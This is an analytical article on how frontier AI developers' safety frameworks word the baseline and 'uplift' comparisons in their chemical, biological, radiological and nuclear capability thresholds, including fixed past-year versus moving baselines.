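# How frontier safety frameworks define the counterfactual in CBRN capability thresholds

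## What a CBRN capability threshold compares

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous and sets out the safeguards such a model would need. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December, and Google DeepMind publishes Google's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies address the risk that someone will use a model to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, though not all of them cover all four types.

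Developers adopted these policies voluntarily, and the law only partly covers them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new legal duties in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Company staff therefore largely decide how a threshold is worded, judge whether a model has reached it, and can revise the wording later.

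### What reaching a threshold sets off

The main parts of a framework are much the same across developers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists them as identifying the capability levels at which a model without extra protection could pose severe risk, detecting when a model reaches one, having a plan to reduce the risk, and involving outside parties where appropriate. Each of these capability levels is a capability threshold, and Google calls its main ones Critical Capability Levels. The trigger is the point at which a model counts as having reached the threshold and its safeguards become required.

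Thresholds vary a good deal in what they require of a developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two in each area of risk. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs robust safeguards against misuse before release and suitable security controls during development. A model that reaches the upper one, Critical, also needs the safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders receives one report on the test results and another on the planned safeguards. It considers all the evidence rather than relying on a test score alone, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation.

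Once a model reaches Google's CBRN level, Google releases it externally only if an internal governance body finds the risk that remains with safeguards in place acceptable. That body relies on a risk assessment and a safety case, a detailed analysis of how the safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. For misuse risks, only external release requires the governance body's review, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without one.

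Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a different kind of commitment. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to bind itself to the recommendations unilaterally. For the more basic of its two chemical and biological thresholds, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include automated classifiers that screen for dangerous use, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

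Companies now apply these thresholds to their own models. In July 2025 OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and activate the safeguards. In November 2026 it found that both of its newest models met the same threshold, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it fell short of the higher threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held that judgment "with some uncertainty".

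In practice, a developer's inability to rule out a dangerous capability may be enough for it to bring safeguards forward. In a cybersecurity case, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a model still under development. OpenAI paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security rules.

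### Why these weapons came early

Frontier safety frameworks have covered CBRN misuse almost from the start. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarizes Anthropic's earlier policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. The summary gives CBRN weapons development and autonomous research as the two examples of capabilities that required the company's next tier of safeguards. When Anthropic described its plans for that tier in October 2024, CBRN was the only kind of misuse it named.

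OpenAI gives the fullest statement of reasons in its criteria for deciding which risks to track. The model must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must be out of reach with existing tools, a condition OpenAI labels "net new", and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons fit these criteria better than almost anything else. OpenAI's worst case is a new agent as lethal and transmissible as the most dangerous known pathogens, which could kill millions while society had few defences available. OpenAI added these criteria only in 2025, so they are better evidence of why it kept the category than of why it first included it.

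Google also expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to reduce the damage if a model with dangerous hacking skills leaks. It considers defences against certain CBRN threats hard to build, so a leaked model that helps with those threats could do much more harm.

Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for all four kinds of weapon, so "CBRN threshold" is a loose label for the other two companies' thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked risks and made them a research category with no High or Critical threshold. Its reasons were that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons.

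### Why most thresholds are comparisons

Textbooks, journals and search engines already supply many dangerous facts. An absolute threshold, the simplest kind, would classify a model as dangerous if it can state such facts, even if it only repeats some of what a chemistry student reads in books. By that standard, a university library would also need safeguards. OpenAI similarly observes that basic information on nuclear weapon design is public and that other obstacles stop people from building a weapon.

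An absolute test based on a list of forbidden facts can also underestimate how much a model helps. A model that reveals nothing unpublished might still help a great deal by finding the right source, explaining it at the reader's level and working out why a procedure failed. OpenAI's biological evaluations accordingly include troubleshooting laboratory work, as well as how well a model can use external tools.

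So the more useful question is how much further a person gets with the model than the same person would have got without it. Three terms recur in the answer. The *counterfactual* is what the same actor could have achieved without the model. The *baseline* is the set of tools, information and help that the actor is assumed to have in that case. *Uplift* is the difference between what the actor can achieve with the model and what the actor can achieve with the baseline. In symbols:

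**uplift = P(success | actor, model and other resources) − P(success | actor, baseline resources)**

Here P(success | …) is the probability that the actor succeeds, given the conditions after the bar. A model reaches the threshold when uplift is at least *t*, the smallest difference that counts.

Suppose a person with a little laboratory training would succeed at some harmful project 1 time in 100 with the baseline and 6 times in 100 with the model. The uplift is 5 percentage points, so the model has reached the threshold if *t* is 3 points, but not if *t* is 10. Suppose also that a specialist would succeed 60 times in 100 with the baseline and 62 times with the model. The specialist is far more dangerous than the first person, but the uplift is only 2 points because the formula measures only what the model adds.

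The formula assumes that the actor is the same with and without the model. Otherwise, the difference would partly reflect who is trying. It also assumes that the actor with the model still has textbooks and a search engine, since gaining access to a model doesn't remove access to other sources. Both probabilities assume that the actor makes an attempt, so the formula doesn't account for how many people try, which also affects how often attacks happen.

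The comparison uses the model without its safeguards. Google defines its levels as what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available software around it, and treats even that result as a lower bound on what a determined user might extract. Testing without safeguards first makes sense because otherwise a model that refused every dangerous request would show little uplift and fall below the threshold, and the developer would then have no duty to maintain the refusals that produced the result. Developers account for safeguards afterwards, when they estimate residual risk. At that stage they also consider marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to what rival models already make possible.

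None of the three developers writes its threshold as an equation or puts a number on *t*. The formula is a way of reading their prose, and it fits some thresholds better than others. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry involves no comparison. It covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved. An evaluator can check for that capability without considering what anyone would have done without the model.

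A comparison is harder to test because nobody can watch the same person attempt the same project both with the model and as if the model had never existed. Evaluators must therefore either compare groups of people or estimate. OpenAI relies first on automated tests, which it calls proxies, and fixes in advance the scores that count as warning signs. For more evidence, it can turn to slower work such as laboratory studies and expert review. A high score on an automated test shows what the model can do, but evaluators must still infer how much of that a person could have done without it.

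### The four parts of a threshold

The formula has four parts that a comparative threshold can specify or leave vague: the actor, the baseline, the harmful outcome that counts as success, and the size of the difference. OpenAI specifies them for its High threshold in biology and chemistry as follows.

- **Actor:** a "novice", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This is someone with some training, so the word is a little misleading.
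- **Baseline:** "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", which puts the comparison before the release of ChatGPT.
- **Harmful outcome:** the creation of known biological or chemical threats. New kinds of threat belong to the Critical threshold. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests, because the potential harm is greater, and uses their results as the indicator for chemistry too.
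- **Size of the difference:** "meaningful" assistance that enables the novice to create the threat. OpenAI gives no figure.

Put back into the formula, the threshold reads:

**P(novice creates a known threat | model and other resources) − P(novice creates a known threat | unlimited use of 2021 tools) ≥ a "meaningful" amount**

The first three blanks here are filled with fairly definite terms, but the fourth is filled with an adjective, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached High. They could also agree on the adjective and reach different verdicts because they assumed different baseline resources for the novice. The three companies' texts differ most visibly on the baseline.

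The table shows each framework's severe-harm threshold for actors with modest skills or resources. OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a higher threshold, and Google has a lower one for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

| Framework | Version in force | Date | Baseline phrase in the main CBRN threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
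| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | none stated |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | "relative to a baseline without generative AI" |

OpenAI's text is by far the oldest of the three, but the company still works from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections for the High and Critical biological evaluations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third iteration of Google's framework in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. In late July 2026, their page listed version 3.1 as the latest update.

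## Baselines set in the present, with and without AI

OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. Google names no year, and its phrase most naturally means the world on the day of the test, without generative AI. That baseline moves over time. A person without the model can do more as researchers publish, equipment gets cheaper and search improves, so the same model may add less.

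A developer that compares with the present has to decide whether the present includes AI. Under an AI-free baseline, the actor has today's textbooks, journals, search engines and suppliers, but no chatbot. Under what one could call a public baseline, the actor has whatever anyone can obtain today, possibly including other companies' chatbots. Write R for today's resources without AI, and A for the AI systems that are already public. Then:

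**AI-free uplift = P(success | model, R) − P(success | R)**

**public uplift = P(success | model, R and A) − P(success | R and A)**

Suppose a novice would succeed at a harmful project 1 time in 100 with R alone, and 5 times in 100 with R and a rival's chatbot. A new model raises the figure to 6 in 100, whether or not the novice also has the chatbot. The AI-free uplift is 5 percentage points and the public uplift is 1. If the threshold requires an uplift of at least 3 points, the same model meets it when measured by AI-free uplift but not by public uplift.

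### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic used an AI-free baseline in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, and placed Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3, which called for tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse, if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse over a "non-LLM baseline". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude.) The increase could come from spreading dangerous abilities to more people, making attacks cheaper or opening up new methods.

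Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic described the baseline as today's level of risk from sources such as "search engines and textbooks". It used a similar baseline for ASL-2. A model qualified as ASL-2 if its information on catastrophic misuse added little risk beyond existing sources, or if it produced material a person couldn't easily find elsewhere but too unreliably to be much use. Anthropic thought Claude 2 met the first condition and sometimes the second.

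A footnote shows that "today" meant the day of each test, not September 2023. Anthropic wrote there that a model might start at ASL-3 and later drop to ASL-2, either because defences against biological or cyber attack had improved or because dangerous information had become more widely available. The second reason only works if the baseline moves over time.

Better defences and the spread of dangerous information both reduce uplift, but only better defences make the public safer. Suppose a novice succeeds 1 time in 100 without the model and 6 times with it. If dangerous information spreads, those figures might become 4 and 7. Uplift would fall from 5 percentage points to 3, even though novices would be more likely to succeed both with and without the model. If better defences instead halved everyone's chances, the figures would become 0.5 and 3, and uplift would fall to 2.5 points. Anthropic's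 rule would have allowed a lower level in either case.

In the same footnote, Anthropic excluded "other advanced AI systems" from the baseline. It would also ignore "the effects of other companies' language models" when judging whether dangerous information had spread. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which a rival's willingness to release a catastrophically dangerous model would make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same.

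The word "effects" makes this exclusion quite broad. Suppose someone uses a rival's chatbot to write an unusually clear guide to a dangerous technique and posts it online. Anyone with a search engine can now find the guide, but a literal reading excludes it from the baseline because it is an effect of a language model. An evaluator would have trouble applying that rule, since nobody can reliably tell which web pages a chatbot helped write.

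Anthropic also applied the exclusion only to the spread of information, not to defences. A model's level can therefore fall if language models help scientists build better biological defences, but the baseline does not rise if language models help attackers. Anthropic may not have planned this asymmetry, but its effect is cautious.

Anthropic's three descriptions of what to remove (LLMs, other advanced AI systems, and other companies' language models) all cover a rival's chatbot but differ on less obvious cases. Anthropic's earlier models are LLMs, but they aren't another company's. A specialised program for designing proteins may be an advanced AI system without being an LLM. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy was a first attempt. In an appendix, it listed defining the current baseline "in a clear way" as work still to do, along with deciding what counts as a significant increase in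 risk. It also warned of disagreement about every layer of the problem, including the size of the current risk. A later version replaced "today" with a past year.

### How Google came to exclude generative AI

Google took longer to specify its baseline. In version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the CBRN thresholds covered only biological threats, with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for later versions. Google's first threshold was whether a model could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, in a way that could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". For experts developing new threats, Google specified no comparison.

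"Other means" could include anything from a library to a competitor's chatbot. Google's rationale was that non-experts could not carry out many kinds of attack because they lacked the knowledge, which a language model might supply. That explains why a chatbot could be dangerous, but not whether a second chatbot is dangerous when the first is already public.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) replaced the two biological thresholds with one for all CBRN weapons. A model would reach it by giving an actor with few resources enough help to produce a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The new version dropped the phrase "compared to other means" and gave no other baseline for measuring the increase.

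In version 2.0, Google defined its CBRN threshold as an increase over an unspecified starting point, but it set more exact baselines for AI research. In its threshold for fully automating AI research, it compared the model's cost with that of humans "augmented by AI tools", so the baseline included AI. In its threshold for speeding up AI research, it compared progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024.

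In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025, Google rewrote the CBRN threshold around "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI", and Google applied the same footnote to its other misuse thresholds. The threshold wording in versions 1.0 and 2.0 does not mention generative AI.

Google kept the footnote in version 3.1 and extended it to a new class of lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. The footnote explains the word "additional", but the lower CBRN threshold doesn't use that word. It refers to uplift that results in "material risk" of an attack. Google presumably means the footnote to apply there, since CBRN is the only kind of misuse with a Tracked Capability Level, but readers have to work out which word it modifies.

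This wording excludes from the baseline both Google's own earlier models and other companies' AI models, whether people use them through a website or download them. A new Gemini model therefore cannot fall below the threshold merely because last year's Gemini already gave the same help. Google considers competitors' models later, when it judges the risk that remains after a model has reached the threshold.

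The date of Google's "baseline without generative AI" is less certain. The phrase could mean the world before generative AI became common, which would put the baseline close to OpenAI's 2021. The present-day reading seems better, because Google had already specified years in version 2.0 where it wanted them. The two readings give similar answers for now but will diverge. For example, a laboratory manual that a person writes in 2026 is part of a present-day baseline but not a 2021 one. If a chatbot helped write the manual, it is unclear whether even the present-day baseline includes it. It is much easier to imagine an actor without generative AI than to exclude everything other people have made with it. Anthropic at least addressed this problem with the word "effects", but Google does not.

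SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, makes a similar distinction. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

### Comparisons with public research and tools

Other developers compare their models with what the public already has, or leave the comparison unstated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, covered the thresholds of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It treated them as slight variations on a single question, whether a model gives people with little scientific training significantly more help towards a biological attack than they could get from other resources.

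That summary overstated how similar the companies' baselines were. The brief recorded that Anthropic and OpenAI were then using the resources of a past year as their baseline, while Amazon and Meta compared their models with current research or tools. The Frontier Model Forum called the right choice of baseline an open question.

Amazon states a public baseline most plainly. A model reaches Amazon's CBRN threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool. It also describes measuring the uplift with a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. Amazon has since assessed its Nova 2.0 Lite model against this threshold.

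Amazon does not specify whether publicly available tools include another company's AI model. In ordinary English they do, since a free chatbot is a tool the public can use. But Amazon's only example is internet search, which suggests that the drafters had older tools in mind. Both readings are reasonable, and an evaluator could reach opposite verdicts depending on which one they used. The wording would also let Amazon count its own previous model, which became publicly available when Amazon released it.

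Before Meta changed its approach, its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario (a described route to a catastrophe). Taken strictly, "uniquely" sets a very generous public baseline, because if a rival's model would enable the same scenario, neither model uniquely enables it.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version, sets a lower bar, under which a model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Two models can both contribute substantially, so a model can still be High when a similar one already exists. The old phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of two routes to the higher Critical level, and that route applies only when Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment.

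Meta does not name a comparator in its new High threshold, although it describes its weapons thresholds as depending on the "level of uplift" a model provides. It does state an AI-free baseline at an earlier stage, when it decides which catastrophic outcomes to include in the framework. An outcome must be "net new", a label OpenAI also uses, which Meta defines as one that nobody can currently bring about with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta specifies that the test applies to the outcome as described, for example at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost. This helps because a state laboratory may be able to make a weapon that a small group of amateurs could not.

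Meta's framework does not commit the company to using the same AI-free baseline when it tests a model, although doing so would make sense. In several of the cybersecurity scenarios, an attack has to take significantly less money or time than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", but the chemical and biological scenarios include no such comparison. Of these, the scenario closest to other companies' novice thresholds involves small groups of low or moderate skill who gain enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory work.

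Microsoft's thresholds, as they stood in May 2025, also did not specify a baseline. The three levels ranged from a model that gives "some assistance" to an expert working on a known threat to one that "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled actor. Phrases like these imply a comparison with an earlier state, but evaluators had to decide for themselves what that state was. Microsoft has since revised the document, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still includes capability thresholds for CBRN weapons.

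| Developer and version | Words that set the comparison | Do public AI models count in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023, since replaced) | "non-LLM baseline" | Language models do not; other AI is unclear |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | "relative to a baseline without generative AI" | Generative AI does not |
| Amazon | "beyond other publicly available research or tools" | Not settled |
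| Meta, version 2, choice of outcomes | "without access to general-purpose AI" | General-purpose AI does not |
| Meta, version 2, High threshold | none | Not settled |
| Microsoft, as of May 2025 | none | Not settled |

### The case for letting the baseline move

The argument for a moving baseline has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safeguards should withhold only what an attacker cannot get today.
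2. No developer can withhold what is already public.
3. So the baseline should follow the world, and rise as more becomes public.

The first premise is plausible because safeguards hinder legitimate work. A filter that blocks dangerous biology will sometimes block a vaccine researcher, and heavy security slows down the people building the model. If a would-be attacker can find the same help in a library, the filter hinders the researcher without hindering the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum warned that baselines tied to a particular year might be too inflexible to last, since the risk from the wider world changes.

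The words "cannot get" are hard to interpret because public information can still be out of reach for somebody who lacks the skill to find or use it. Anyone applying the first premise therefore has to ask what this particular actor could do with public sources in the time available.

How much a model improves on other resources can also vary from one step of a project to the next. The Forum recommended checking separately whether a model does significantly better than other resources at tasks such as generating ideas, helping to acquire materials and troubleshooting procedures. An overall judgment that "the information is out there" would miss any case where public sources are excellent for generating ideas but poor for troubleshooting.

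The second premise is true of a printed textbook but much less true of an online service, because someone still controls the service. A company that runs a chatbot can add filters or withdraw the model, and a search engine can stop showing a page. Since some resources that are public today can still be withheld later, the argument works properly only for those that nobody can take back.

Even if we accept both premises, the frameworks don't fully address a practical consequence of the conclusion. If the baseline changes with the world, a model's uplift can change while the model stays the same. Uplift would usually fall, but it could rise if, for example, a rival withdrew a chatbot that attackers had been using. Evaluators would then need to retest old models when the baseline changed. Amazon's and Google's schedules for re-evaluation follow changes to their own models much more closely than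 changes to the baseline. Amazon promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before major updates that could meaningfully improve its abilities. Google ties further capability assessments mainly to improvements in the model, although it may update its estimate of the remaining risk after release.

The Forum's brief described a "shifting goalpost" in which general resources improve over time, so each new model seems to add the same amount or less even as its absolute abilities become more dangerous. A defender of moving baselines can reply that a generally more dangerous world is a matter for governments, and that a company's threshold should track only what the company can affect. This reply is fair if someone else is monitoring the total risk.

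### Open-weight models, AI search and biological tools

The argument looks strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, and whoever has them may be able to remove the safeguards. If such a model is already better at biology than a new chatbot, making the chatbot refuse biology questions would do little to stop an attacker who can run the open-weight model, and would annoy honest users. Under Google's AI-free baseline, evaluators would still have to ignore the open-weight model, as they had to under Anthropic's 2023 baseline. On the broad reading of Amazon's wording, evaluators would count it.

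Chatbots that people can use only through a company's service are harder to fit into a public baseline. The public can use them only with safeguards in place, except for whatever determined users can extract by getting around them. Developers generally test their own new model without safeguards. An evaluator who took "publicly available" literally would therefore compare a new model that answers everything with a rival's model that often refuses. The measured uplift could be large even if the two models were equally capable. If the rival's safeguards later got worse, the baseline would rise and the new model would look safer. A public baseline that includes AI needs a rule for how to treat safeguards, and the thresholds as written don't include one.

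Search engines caused little difficulty as a baseline when Anthropic wrote of "search engines and textbooks" in 2023, but today they may put an AI-written answer above the links. An evaluator running a trial with an AI-free baseline has to turn those answers off for the comparison group or find a search engine without them. Otherwise that group will read AI output, and the trial will understate the uplift over having no AI. For Amazon's evaluator, turning the answers off would make the comparison artificial if the baseline is what the public actually uses to search the internet. The phrase "internet search" now describes two different baselines, so an evaluation report that uses it without further detail is ambiguous.

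The kind of AI a developer excludes from its baseline determines whether specialised biological AI tools remain in it. Some of these tools predict the properties of biological molecules, and others propose new molecules. Many are not language models, so a "non-LLM" baseline would still include them. Meta's phrase "without access to general-purpose AI" would also include them, because they are built for one purpose. Google's wording would arguably exclude only the tools that generate new designs. Anthropic's "other advanced AI systems" would probably exclude both kinds. The choice of baseline may hardly matter for a novice, since the tools take expertise to use. It matters more for a skilled group, or when a language model can operate the tools for its user. Meta lists the ability to design and carry out work with such tools among the capabilities that could enable its high-skill biological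 scenarios.

These tools also mean that an AI-free baseline is not always the stricter one. Suppose an actor would succeed 1 time in 100 with ordinary resources, 2 times with a biological tool, 4 times with a language model and 10 times with the language model operating the tool. If evaluators remove the tool from both sides, the language model adds 3 percentage points. If they leave it on both sides, the model adds 8 points, because it lets the actor make good use of a tool they could barely use alone. If they remove the tool only from the baseline, the difference is 9 points, which includes the tool's own contribution.

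Google's developers try to test models with the software and other additions that people are likely to use with them, so the tool could well be available alongside the model in testing. The footnote does not specify whether the baseline should include it too. For deciding on safeguards, it seems best to include specialised tools both with and without the model. The result then captures the danger of combining the two without attributing to the language model what the tool could already do.

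### The race to the bottom

If public AI models count as part of the baseline, each release makes the next one look safer. Suppose a model reaches the threshold when it adds 5 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and a novice with no AI succeeds 1% of the time. One company releases a model that raises the success rate to 5%. A second company releases one that raises it to 9%, and the first company then releases another that raises it to 13%. Each model adds only 4 points to what was already possible with public models, so none reaches the threshold, even though the novice is now thirteen times as likely to succeed. With an AI-free baseline, the second model would have added 8 points and needed safeguards.

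This can happen even if the companies act in good faith, and a single developer could do the same with a series of its own releases. The problem is worse when two companies are about to release equally capable models at the same time, because each can correctly argue that its own will add nothing once the other's is out. Together, these arguments would excuse both releases, even though the public would be safer if neither model came out without safeguards.

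Anthropic's 2023 footnote contained an objection about responsibility as well as one about incentives. A company that makes a catastrophe easier has still chosen to do so, even if a competitor had already made it easier. Someone who judges a release only by its consequences might reject the responsibility objection, because the second release may change very little. But the objection about incentives is enough on its own, since it concerns what happens when every developer adopts the same rule.

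Supporters of a public baseline reply that one careful company cannot stop a race by itself. If its competitors release the same capability without safeguards, its own safeguards mostly move users, including dangerous ones, to those competitors. Google acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the industry applies them broadly. On this view, an AI-free baseline burdens the most cautious developer without producing the intended benefit.

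A compromise would be to count only AI that nobody can withdraw, which in practice means open-weight models. This fits the second premise of the argument better than counting every public chatbot. But it would still reward reckless releases. A developer that published dangerous weights would permanently raise the baseline for everyone, including for its own next model, and a more reckless release would raise it further.

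The reply is more convincing as advice about a particular release than as a rule for setting the threshold. A company whose model reaches a threshold can usually still release it with safeguards, and can take its competitors into account when choosing them. Leaving AI out of the baseline at least means somebody has to make that decision openly. The baseline can still rise from year to year even if no developer releases a model, because people will go on publishing research and improving ordinary tools.

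## Baselines fixed at a past date

A developer can stop its baseline from rising by tying it to a past year. OpenAI chose 2021 for its current framework. Anthropic chose 2023 for versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy, the first of which took effect in October 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those years, in November 2022, so the choice of year affects whether the person without the model might still have a modern chatbot.

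### Unlimited access to the tools of 2021

In its High threshold for biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. The word "unlimited" means the second novice can use anything available that year, whatever it cost, including journal subscriptions and specialist software that an evaluator might otherwise assume a novice lacked. Being cheaper than a paid database therefore doesn't count as uplift. This raises the baseline and makes the threshold somewhat harder to reach, although help with finding, understanding and applying the material still counts.

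OpenAI sets no time limit on the novice's "unlimited access" to tools. A sensible reading is that the novice can use any tool as much as they like during a project of realistic length. If time were unlimited too, the novice could spend ten years in a good library and stop being a novice, and a model that compressed those years into a month would count as adding almost nothing, which OpenAI can hardly have meant. Evaluators therefore have to choose the project's length. They also have to decide what counts as a tool, because the threshold includes no list. A search engine surely counts, but a private tutor probably doesn't.

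### How 2021 decides which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI also uses 2021 earlier in the process, when it decides which risks to track. Under its "net new" criterion, a risk qualifies only if people without frontier AI cannot currently cause the outcome with "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)". A risk that fails this test gets no High or Critical threshold, so evaluators do not measure uplift for it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to requiring a threat to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria before the company tracks it.

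The High threshold covers known threats. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described High capability as something that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Biological weapons still meet the criterion of being new because OpenAI, like Meta, applies it to the outcome as described, including the kind of actor behind it. A novice's success can therefore be new even if a state laboratory's would not be.

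The baseline excludes frontier AI. If it didn't, OpenAI might stop tracking a risk as soon as chatbots made the harm achievable, because the harm would then be within reach of existing tools.

The 2021 date also excludes later non-AI tools from the baseline, though the wording is loose. "Currently" and "existing" refer to the present, and "e.g." makes 2021 only an example. If cheaper laboratory equipment let novices cause some harm in 2028 without any AI, OpenAI could cite the year to keep that risk on the list, or cite "currently" to drop it.

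### From the 2023 beta to the 2026 governance framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the December 2023 beta, did not fix its baseline at a date. It rated a model Low if its information was about as useful as "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". A model was High if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI did not specify what the assistance had to improve on, but the Low level suggests existing resources, which change every year.

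The beta also included a template for reporting test results, with X in place of figures. It imagined two tests, one with trained biologists and one with undergraduates, in which participants would use either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. Both tests compare the model with the search engine available on the day, so the beta's baseline moved over time.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework replaced "existing resources" with a 2021 baseline. Under the old wording, OpenAI could have argued that its own earlier chatbots were now existing resources. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new version strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds and defined them more sensibly.

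The date remains in the separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers there, and Tier 2 repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including "unlimited access" and 2021. But OpenAI gives no year when it describes a Tier 1 model as offering minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", or when its Tier 2 examples include information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the "open internet or manuals".

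As a result, one model can fit two tiers. Because search engines now include AI-written answers, a new model might add little to today's search engine but a great deal to the tools of 2021. It would then fall in Tier 1 by the first comparison and Tier 2 by the second. OpenAI gives no rule for this case. The cautious choice would be the higher tier, which would also match the Preparedness Framework.

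The 2021 wording may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement cited hacking ability and the control of models during training, but did not mention biology. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version as current.

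### Anthropic's 2023-level online resources

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic changed its baseline from "today" to 2023. Its threshold covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic would assess this by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources".

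Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic specified that the attackers had funding and up to a year to invest, but no specialised expertise at the start. The time limit means that a model's effect on speed counts in full. An attacker who would need three years of study without the model, but eight months with it, could succeed within the year only with the model's help.

"Online resources" is narrower than OpenAI's "tools". It excludes printed manuals that nobody has scanned, but could include an internet forum where specialists answer questions. For most purposes, the two phrases probably cover nearly the same material.

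In a footnote, Anthropic explained that the policy aimed to measure risk relative to the world in 2023, so that the company could understand "how much risk the current generations of frontier models are creating". It conceded that the comparison was "hard to make in practice" and said the note clarified what the "conceptual threshold" meant.

That explains why Anthropic wanted a past year, but not why it chose 2023. It most likely chose 2023 because the first version of the policy came out that September, so "today" in the original text meant 2023. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes in version 2.0 does not include the new baseline.

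Anthropic kept the wording and the footnote in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. The starting point was still 2023, but "the current generations" now meant newer models, so the same sentence covered more AI progress than it had seven months earlier.

### What each date lets in

AI tools were already available in both years. By the end of 2021, developers could use GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, without joining a waiting list. In June 2021, the research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, a smaller model whose weights anyone could download. In July 2021, DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, along with a free database of predictions. A rival system, RoseTTAFold, came out that same summer.

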